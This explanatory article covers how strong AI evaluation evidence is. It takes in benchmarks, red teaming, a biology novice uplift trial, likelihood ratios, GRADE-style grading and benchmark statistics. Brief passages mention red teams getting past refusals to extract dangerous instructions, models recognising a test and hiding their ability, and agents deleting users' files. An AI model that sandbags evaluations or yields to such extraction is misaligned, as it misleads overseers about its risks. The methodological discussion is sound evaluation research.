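# How strong is the evidence from AI evaluations, and how can it be reviewed and combined?

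## What AI evaluations measure and what makes evidence strong

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. Developers use evaluations to compare models and decide which ones to release, companies use them to choose a product, and regulators use them to judge risk. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers on the subject into six research traditions. Researchers in different traditions often use the same terms to mean different things. A developer who runs a "capability evaluation" usually wants to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while a business that asks for one wants to know whether the system can take over a task. The methods range from question sets that a computer marks in minutes to experiments that take people two months. For any given claim, some of these methods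 produce much stronger evidence than others.

### One claim and four ways to test it

An AI evaluation might test the claim that a particular large language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that learns from and produces text) helps novices do laboratory work. Biosecurity researchers care about this claim because the skills for growing cells and assembling DNA also apply to making a virus.

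The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers run on many models. Each question or task is an item, and the harness is the software that sends the items to the model and scores its answers. The conditions are the same for every model, so differences in score should come from the models. But Burden and colleagues explain that test questions can leak into training data and that a score holds only for the kind of item in the set. On several biology benchmarks, the best models outperform human experts. For the claim about novices, this establishes only that a model can answer a well-put question correctly, because no novices took part in the tests.

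In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. A red team might try to get past a model's refusals and obtain instructions for a dangerous procedure. One success shows that the model can produce those instructions for someone skilled enough to extract them. It doesn't show whether a beginner could extract them or follow them in a lab.

An uplift study directly measures how much access to AI improves people's performance on a task. Its most rigorous form is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns access to AI at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. It assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind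 and OpenAI. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Four of the 77 people with the models succeeded in all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). People with the models did better on cell culture alone, at 68.8% against 55.3%, though chance could plausibly account for the gap. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

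Some uplift studies stay closer to benchmarks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked through biology benchmarks and coding tasks at a computer, so the study involved real users but no laboratory work. Organisations also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

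A deployment record consists of logs, surveys and incident reports from ordinary use. For the claim about novices, it would look much like the trial's data on the group that used AI. It would show that users sent the models 23 prompts a day, that 60% of them uploaded images for analysis, and that 68.8% succeeded at cell culture. It would not show that 55.3% succeeded without a model, so a reader could easily credit the AI with all of the success.

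All of these results also depend on the set-up around the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes in that set-up the model's exact version, the prompt template that wraps each question, the settings, the tools and the limit on text or queries. A scaffold is the tools, prompts and control code that let a model act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Hong and colleagues gave everyone in their trial a four-hour course in using language models, yet 40% of the people with access to the models never uploaded an image, and heavier users did no better at cell culture. The trial therefore measured how much novices got out of the models, which may be much less than the models could provide. Hong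 and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A result is strong evidence for a claim when it would be much more probable if the claim were true than if it were false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes's theorem gives its effect on belief:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

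The prior odds express how plausible the claim was before the result came in, and the posterior odds how plausible it is afterwards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives the claim about novices a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a model that really helps novices has a 90% chance of beating experts on a virology benchmark, and that a model that does not help them still has a 60% chance, because many models can answer the questions. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 4 and the probability to 27%. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting real help and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16, which raises the original odds to 16 to 4 and the probability to 80%.

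Most of the difference comes from the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is false. If a result is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) adds that no number of further positive cases will change them. For example, fifty more benchmarks that any model with broad knowledge would pass add nothing to the case that models help novices.

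Diagnostic testing has conventions for judging the size of a likelihood ratio. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a plant disease, treats ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as large and often conclusive, and ratios between 2 and 5 as small. The probability after a test also depends on the prior. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, says that about 2.5% of south Indians over 40 have the most common form of glaucoma, which is odds of 1 to 39. A positive test with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises those odds to 10 to 39, a probability of only about 20%. Similarly, an alarming evaluation result can be strong evidence of a rare danger even if the danger remains unlikely.

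The same rule applies to negative results, such as the laboratory trial's. A study's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, but so few people finished the core tasks that they later put it at about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result from the trial as planned would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which would lower a reader's probability that the effect exists from 50% to about 10%. For a doubling, the trial as it turned out gives a ratio of 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, which lowers that probability only to 40%. (The full data carry somewhat more information than the verdict "no significant difference".) The trial is therefore fair evidence against a very large benefit but poor evidence against a moderate one.

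The size of a test also limits what it can prove, even if everything goes well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines the "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds of elevated versus acceptable risk, given the number of trials an evaluator can run.

### Four kinds of validity

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly for a real evaluation, but a reader can still ask how the result could have occurred if the claim were false. In 2002, the methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell grouped the possible answers under four kinds of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts their scheme to AI.

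Construct validity is whether a test measures what people say it measures. Experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used benchmark, in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer, so the scores may not predict how useful a model will be to beginners, though readers often assume they do. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and participants with the models requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those without.

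Internal validity is about whether what the study varied caused the difference it measured. If people in the control group use AI anyway, the two groups become more alike, which makes any real effect look smaller. Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the control group's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. A subtler problem is that the treatment changed somewhat between June and August, because developers released new models, including GPT-5, during the trial.

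External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. The trial's participants came from the Boston area, and 81% were undergraduates. They used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The age of the models is probably the trial's most serious limitation for anyone deciding about a current system, and a better design could not have prevented it.

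Statistical conclusion validity is whether the numbers support the inference. The trial's planners expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only nine of the 153 participants did. Another hazard is reporting only the analysis that gives a significant result. A P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. For cell culture, the P value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The second result is significant, but it covers one task of several, and its groups depend partly on attendance, which was not randomly assigned. *Principles and Guidelines* sets the threshold at 0.005 for new causal claims.

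Strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a benchmark with thousands of items can give a very precise score but measure the wrong ability.

### How medicine grades evidence

Attempts to rank AI evaluations draw on medicine's long experience of weighing different kinds of study against each other. The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination published one of the earliest explicit rankings in 1979. It put randomised trials at level I, cohort and case-control studies at level II, and expert opinion at level III. Cohort studies follow treated and untreated people over time, while case-control studies start from people with and without an outcome and look back. *Levels of Evidence, Quality Assessment, and Risk of Bias* reports that the physician David Sackett followed with a pyramid ranking in 1989.

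The Canadian scheme was easy to use, but in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004) judged it too simple. It left unclear whether a small, badly designed trial deserves level I and what to do when good trials disagree. Twelve assessors then examined six later systems. They agreed little on the systems' merits, but they agreed that each one left out something important.

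Many versions of the pyramid, including the one in *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine*, put systematic reviews and meta-analyses at the top. The University of Utah's *Systematic Reviews* guide quotes the Cochrane Library's definition, in which a systematic review "attempts to identify, appraise and synthesize all the empirical evidence" that meets criteria set in advance. A meta-analysis statistically pools results from several studies. One example combined nine studies of compression stockings on long flights, with 2,637 passengers, and found that the stockings cut the risk of symptomless blood clots by about 90%. Atkins and colleagues objected to giving reviews their own level, since an excellent review may find only poor studies, or none. A review collects evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on the studies included.

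Their working group later built GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations now use. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Reviewers rate the whole body of evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies usually start at low. Reviewers then check five areas and lower the rating by one level for a serious problem in an area, or two for a very serious one.

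Risk of bias covers faults in design or conduct that push a result in one direction, such as a surgeon rating the success of his own operations. Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Imprecision means too few participants or events. As a rough guide, reviewers consider lowering the rating when the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) includes a reduction or an increase of more than a quarter. The interval for the main outcome of the laboratory trial runs from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of 162%.

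Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the available studies. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant replaced the viruses in those trials. The trials were still sound, but they had become very indirect evidence about new patients. After laboratory tests showed that the antibodies bound poorly to omicron, the World Health Organization strongly recommended against the drugs. Similarly, a sound study of an AI model that has since been replaced is only indirect evidence about its successor.

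Publication bias arises when studies with unwelcome results go unpublished. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of 74 antidepressant trials on file with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive, although the agency had judged only about half of all 74 trials positive.

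Under these rules, the laboratory trial's main result starts at high certainty. Its wide interval would probably lower the rating two levels, to low. For questions about current models, the rating should drop one more level for indirectness, to very low.

A non-randomised study's rating can also rise. It gains one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and may gain two if the change is fivefold, because hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects that large. A steady relation between dose and effect also counts in its favour. A study needs no comparison group if the harm almost never occurs without the treatment. Among more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel. *Core GRADE 4* considers that figure as trustworthy as one from a rigorous trial, since bowels almost never perforate on their own. Deployment records of AI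 can be equally strong evidence for harms that could hardly occur without the system, such as an agent deleting its user's files. They are weaker evidence on whether novices do better with a model than they would have done without it.

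## Proposed rankings of AI evaluation evidence

Several groups have proposed rankings of AI evaluation evidence, but none is as established as GRADE, a common system for rating evidence in medicine. The groups rank some kinds of evidence differently, mainly because they are judging support for different claims.

### Four proposals

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds evaluations itself, ranks evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, including expert forecasts and lessons from past bioweapon attempts. These arguments attracted early researchers and funding, but they don't convince people who doubt that a model's skill in areas such as coding carries over to biology. The second tier, computer-based tests of a model, is very broad. It includes both multiple-choice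 exams on college virology and tests in which an agent redesigns a real pathogen's genome, which are much better evidence. The third tier is uplift studies with real laboratory work, and the top tier is actual attacks or near-misses.

Even an attack might not settle the question. SecureBio expects that the first people to use AI in an attack will have been nearly capable of it without AI, so investigators would struggle to show that AI made the difference. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years.

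SecureBio doesn't assign a tier to demonstrations, such as the transcript of a single conversation. It sees them as a way to present evidence from evaluations and trials. This approach is sensible for claims about risk, because a reader of one transcript can't tell how many other attempts failed. But a genuine transcript is enough to show that a model can do something at least once.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, write for managers and officials deciding whether to deploy a system. They present FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that plans large trials of AI in realistic use, and distinguish three layers of evidence. Benchmarks produce "abstract" knowledge of what a model can do in principle, such as solving the equations in a standard test set. User research, pilots, red teaming and incident reports produce "contextual" knowledge about one setting,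 such as whether a particular deployment is causing harm. Long field studies and monitoring across many sites produce "systematic" knowledge, such as who consistently benefits and whether staff are losing skills. In one workplace study they cite, observers found that employees took on more tasks and that their work became more intense and fragmented, whereas capability scores would have led a manager to expect time savings.

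FRAME puts incident reports in its middle layer, while SecureBio puts incidents at the top of its ranking. Both placements make sense. A single attack that clearly depended on AI would prove that AI can enable attacks, but a single report of a chatbot's mistake is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen or whether they happen elsewhere.

In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that help engineers run online services. They grade evidence from E0, an untested design, to E4, a controlled comparison on the live service that measures both recovery and side effects. Their main rule limits a claim's grade to that of the most realistic setting in which the system has been tested. The rule applies to each component separately. If a company uses an automatic data collector on its live service but has tested the model's diagnoses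 only on old data, the diagnoses get a lower grade than the collector.

Of the 22 systems in the survey's audit, 14 only advise engineers, six investigate without changing anything, and two can make changes. One of those two was tested in a user study and the other in interactive simulations, but neither has E4 evidence. The survey also describes a benchmark on which systems named the faulty service in 76% of cases but found the complete set of root causes in only 20.7%, so the 76% figure would be a poor reason to let a system carry out repairs. Still, the grades reflect only the setting of a test, so a small and careless live comparison could outrank a careful study of past incidents.

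*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) rates evidence about bias in AI systems on two scales instead of one. The paper defines internal validity as how far a system's behaviour comes from its intended design and not from some confounding factor, and rates it from I1 to I4. It rates external validity from E1 to E5. A comparison with a control group rates I4 because it isolates the system's effect, but only E1 to E2 because an experiment is an artificial setting. A study that follows a deployed system over time rates only I2 but reaches E5, so neither design is stronger overall.

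This improves on a single ladder, but the details need work. If a company randomly chooses which customers get a new chatbot, its study has a control group in ordinary use and should rank above E2. The paper also refers to a level I5 that its scale does not include.

| Proposal | Main question | Evidence, from weakest to strongest | Position of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Does AI raise the risk of a biological attack? | Theoretical arguments; evaluations; uplift studies; incidents and near-misses | Second of four tiers |
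| Schwartz and Waters | What happens when organisations use AI? | Abstract, contextual and systematic knowledge | Lowest of three layers |
| Zhao and colleagues | How much may an AI system do in running an online service? | Untested design (E0); benchmark (E1); replay of past incidents (E2); deployment or user study (E3); controlled live comparison (E4) | E1, just above an untested design |
| Maghool and Ceravolo | Is a system biased, and does the bias persist in use? | Internal: isolated metrics (I1); checks across the design process (I2); formal analysis (I3); integrated testing (I4). External: simulation (E1); benchmarks (E2); realistic tasks (E3); tests that also examine the system's workings (E4); continuous monitoring (E5) | E2 on the external scale |

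The codes are not interchangeable. A benchmark is E1 evidence for Zhao and colleagues and E2 for Maghool and Ceravolo.

### The case for cheaper evidence

The strongest kind of study is too expensive to run on every model. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. An uplift study large enough for a clear result costs millions. Researchers might repeat one every year, but not for every release. SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which cost much less than clinical trials and are less predictive.

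Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, faced this choice when they built a method for estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They considered red teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive evidence, but also expensive, specific to one model and quickly obsolete, and they found incident reports too scarce. They therefore used benchmarks and asked experts to connect the scores to harm. For example, experts could estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with a model if a given task were the hardest coding task the model could reliably solve. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating benchmark performance to that probability. The benchmark scores are cheap to obtain and repeatable, but the curve depends on expert judgement.

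Waiting for better evidence also has risks. For biological attacks, the top tier of SecureBio's ranking consists of the events that policy is supposed to prevent. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. Policymakers who reject imperfect evaluations usually decide without evidence, and the first piece of information is often the most valuable.

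Cheap tests are perhaps most useful for ruling things out. If a model lacks the knowledge that a task requires, even after a serious effort at elicitation, it probably can't teach that task to anyone. The main danger is a score that understates the model's ability. Evaluators may not have found the best prompts or tools, the model may have recognised the test and hidden its ability, or a developer may have suppressed performance on a test that could trigger regulation. Leaked answers push scores up, so they are a serious problem when a high score is the evidence but matter much less here. SecureBio stresses that wrongly declaring a dangerous model safe is far worse than a false alarm.

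As a compromise, SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift". Vaccine researchers use easy immune measurements to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Similarly, researchers could record where an AI model helped or failed the participants in an uplift study, and check whether benchmark items on the same steps show the same pattern. If they do, the benchmark can replace the uplift study when the next model appears. This requires the substantial assumption that benchmark and study results would still match for newer models. A newer model may answer a question that an older one got wrong, but a novice given that answer might still have failed at the next step.

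### Objections to evidence hierarchies

Medicine's hierarchy of evidence has many critics. Rothman (2014) includes the ranking of study designs, with randomised trials at the top, among his *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*. *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine* objects that the hierarchy ranks methods, not evidence, and rests on a prior judgement about bias instead of on data.

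The existing data pose a problem for the hierarchy. *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox* (Howick and Mebius, 2014) discusses a 2011 review that compared adequately randomised trials with inadequately randomised ones. The effects in the adequate trials were sometimes larger, sometimes smaller and often similar, with no significant difference on average. The reviewers concluded that poor randomisation distorts results, but in an unpredictable direction. Howick and Mebius reply that nothing could have refuted this conclusion, since the reviewers could also have counted a difference in the averages as support for it. They are right that the average can't support the reviewers' claim, but it doesn't refute the claim either, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A useful test would check whether the differences vary more than chance allows.

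Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, reject any special status for such trials. They write the difference between the two groups' average outcomes as

$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0 = \bar{\beta}_1 + (\bar{S}_1 - \bar{S}_0)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_1$ and $\bar{Y}_0$ are the average outcomes with and without the treatment, $\bar{\beta}_1$ is the average effect on the people who received it, and $\bar{S}_1$ and $\bar{S}_0$ are the combined contributions of all other causes in each group. Randomisation makes the bracket zero on average over infinitely many hypothetical repetitions of the trial, but not necessarily in the one trial that researchers run. If more people with steady hands happen to land in the group with AI, their advantage will look like an effect of AI.

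Deaton and Cartwright also point out that the estimate applies only to the people in the trial, who are rarely a random sample of any wider population. Trials need few assumptions, which helps to persuade a distrustful audience, but they therefore make little use of what researchers already know. The best method depends on the question, which assumptions are acceptable and how serious different mistakes would be. In *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met*, a commentary on their paper, Cook (2018) sets out the conditions under which a single randomised experiment would deserve to be called a gold standard.

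Another economist, Imbens (2018), replies to Deaton and Cartwright in *Comments On*. He accepts that experiments can't answer every question, but he thinks economics has become much more credible through the spread of experiments and a wider concern since the 1980s with how data can identify a cause. He would be disappointed if the critique reversed that. The two sides disagree less about the statistics than their tone suggests. Deaton and Cartwright agree that the bracket tends to shrink in larger trials and that statistical theory can estimate the uncertainty, although they warn that significance tests can mislead when the treatment's effects are lopsided, as when a few people benefit enormously. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a single trial as final, but a weaker reason to prefer other methods for measuring how AI affects people's performance, because researchers still know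 little about the other causes they would have to adjust for.

Stegenga (2011), in *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?*, argues against placing meta-analysis at the top of the pyramid. He argues that a good way of combining evidence should lead different people to similar conclusions and should not depend on an analyst's personal biases, and that meta-analysis can fail on both counts. In 2005, one issue of the *British Medical Journal* carried two meta-analyses of a common class of antidepressants, one of which found no association with suicide attempts while the other found a fairly strong one. Stegenga attributes such conflicts to analysts' freedom to choose which studies to include, how to measure the effect, how to score quality and how to average the results. He also cites a study of 106 reviews on passive smoking, of which 39 concluded that it was harmless. The only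 significant difference between those reviews and the other 67 was their authors' relationship to the tobacco industry. He prefers the approach of the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who weighed many kinds of evidence with several kinds of reasoning.

Holman replies in *In defense of meta-analysis* that a method is too loose only if people who apply it properly still reach very different results. If there is a good reason to prefer one choice over another, a bad choice is the analyst's fault, not the method's. Many of the other objections apply to any way of combining evidence. Tobacco money, for instance, can bias an informal review just as easily, and Stegenga's preferred approach leaves more room for personal judgement than meta-analysis does. Holman also points to the drug DES, which doctors widely prescribed between 1950 and 1970 to prevent miscarriages. A meta-analysis of the trials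 would have ended its use after 1954. He concedes that no statistical correction can repair a meta-analysis if the original measurements are biased, as they may be when industry pays for them. The same problem can arise when AI developers choose how to measure their own models.

### How the order changes with the claim

No ranking of methods can work for every claim, because the same result may be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. In Manheim's example, a developer uses a benchmark to improve a model during training, which makes high scores on it poor evidence of what the model can do. Similarly, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* finds that the rate of harm at issue in safety testing determines whether a clean result or a single failure is stronger evidence.

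One claim about a model might be that it can diagnose why a cell culture has failed, and another that access to it makes novices more likely to diagnose the failure correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 models can make the diagnosis. Of those, 200 help novices and 300 do not, perhaps because novices leave out important details when they describe the problem. Of the 500 models that can't make the diagnosis, 50 still help by reminding novices to check the obvious causes.

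On a benchmark of unpublished cases, 95% of the capable models and 5% of the others pass. For the claim about the model, a pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. For the claim about novices, the ratio compares the pass rates of models that help novices and models that don't. Of the 250 models that help, 200 are capable and 50 are not, so about 77% would pass. Of the 750 that don't help, 300 are capable and 450 are not, so 41% would pass. The ratio is 77/41, or about 1.9.

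Suppose the randomised trial has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, like the invented trial earlier. Its ratio for the claim about novices is then also 16. For the claim about the model, the ratio is only 2.8, because 35% of the capable models would produce a positive trial, compared with 12.5% of the others.

| Result | "The model can make the diagnosis" | "Access to the model raises novices' success" |
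|---|---|---|
| The model passes the benchmark | 19 | 1.9 |
| Novices with the model do better in the trial | 2.8 | 16 |

The benchmark is much stronger evidence than the trial about whether the model can make the diagnosis, but much weaker evidence about whether it helps novices. If the model passes the benchmark but the trial finds no benefit, the results don't contradict each other. The probability that the model can make the diagnosis rises from 50% to 93%, while the probability that it helps novices falls from 25% to 12%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the same distinction by reserving causal claims about human performance for studies that randomise people.

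The reversal happens because ability and benefit are only loosely connected in this example. If every capable model helped novices and no other model did, each test would have the same likelihood ratio for both claims, and a single ranking would be enough. SecureBio is trying to measure that connection by searching for correlates of uplift. Doing so requires running some trials, so benchmarks may replace many uplift studies but not all.

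## Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually a percentage of correct answers. It can estimate a model's performance on the fixed items in the benchmark, or its performance on the wider population of similar items, such as every virology question of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3.

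Benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, is enough if those particular questions matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. Usually, though, readers care about the ability behind the answers. Generalised accuracy, the expected score across similar questions, is less certain because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different score. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

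The statistics for generalised accuracy treat the items as a random sample from the wider population. In practice, benchmark developers write the questions they can think of, or keep the ones that current models get wrong. The margins of error below are therefore best read as minimums.

### The margin of error on one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard formulas from other sciences to language models. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ items correctly, the standard error of its score is

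$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical gap, due to chance, between the score and the generalised accuracy. For a score of 70% on 500 items, it is about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so here it runs from about 66% to 74%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many items.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain clusters of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. The clustered standard error allows for this:

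$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_{i}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, and $c$ runs over the clusters. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction accumulate. On DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for Anthropic's models, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. DROP's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into several languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error. For RACE-H, a reading test like DROP, it added only about 10%.

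### Comparing two models

Suppose two models score 70% and 73% on the same 500 items, with 40 items that only the first gets right and 55 that only the second gets right.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 310 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 55 | 95 |

An analyst who sees only the two scores has to combine their standard errors, which are 2.05 and 1.99 points. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{2.05^2 + 1.99^2}$, or 2.85 points, and the 95% margin is about 5.6 points.

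An analyst with the item-level results can do better by working out the difference on each item. It is +1 on 55 items, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 405. The average difference is 0.03, and its 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}\left(\frac{55+40}{500}-0.03^2\right)} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points. Pairing helps because the models mostly find the same items hard, so a lucky or unlucky choice of items affects both scores in the same way. Even so, the interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to +6.8 points, and the second model may be no better than the first. With the same rate of disagreement, the margin would fall below 3 points at about 810 items. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap would take about 1,650. Miller's own example, which leaves out random variation in the models' answers, needs 969.

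A paired analysis is impossible if developers publish only total scores. Miller recommends that they also publish paired differences and their standard errors.

Comparing many models at once also makes false alarms more likely, because each pair of models is another chance for one. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 0.75 "significant" differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions from a knowledge test. It recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the models' results on each question.

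### Repeated runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. The problem is worse for agents, because a small early difference can change the rest of the attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The study tested three models with two scaffolds and two settings of the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. It ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single run.

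*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their calculation that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Those runs only establish which system does better on these 500 problems. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts to show why:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{items}}$ reflects differences in difficulty between items, $V_{\text{runs}}$ reflects random variation on the same item, and $K$ is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the second term is twice as large as the first with one run, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The ten answers to one item form a cluster, so it would be a mistake to count ten runs of 500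 items as 5,000 independent items.

Repeated runs are particularly useful in paired comparisons. Pairing removes much of the variation in question difficulty, and Wang found across many benchmarks that most of the remaining variation is usually run-to-run noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to 2 to 4. In the example of the two models, some of their 95 disagreements may be due to chance.

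Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce random variation in scores, because doing so changes the system under test. Bjarnason and colleagues' data support him. One model averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, where its scores still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%.

An average also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. The same model, with a different scaffold, solved 34.4% of the problems per run on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, reports on more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 models. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but the researchers' overall measure of reliability, which includes consistency, improved only slightly.

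### Separating item difficulty from run-to-run noise

Suppose a model scores 50% on each of two benchmarks. On the first, it always gets the same half of the items right and misses the rest. On the second, it has an even chance on every item. The two cases can look the same in a single run, but ten runs are enough to tell them apart. A generalised linear mixed model makes the same distinction for many AI models and items at once.

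It starts by giving AI model $i$ a probability $p_{ij}$ of answering item $j$ correctly. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds is the sum of two numbers:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The AI model's ability is $\theta_i$, and $u_j$ is how easy the item is. "Mixed" means that the abilities are fixed unknown numbers, while the items are random draws from a population whose spread in difficulty is $\sigma$. (Item response theory, a method from educational testing, rests on the same idea.)

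The statistical model then treats each run as a coin toss that comes up "correct" with probability $p_{ij}$. The randomness of the toss accounts for differences between an AI model's runs on the same item, and $u_j$ accounts for consistent differences in its results between items.

Software next finds the abilities and the spread that best fit all the answers. It estimates how easy each item is, but pulls these estimates towards the average, so it doesn't treat an item that a model missed ten times out of ten as impossible. Some of those failures may have been bad luck.

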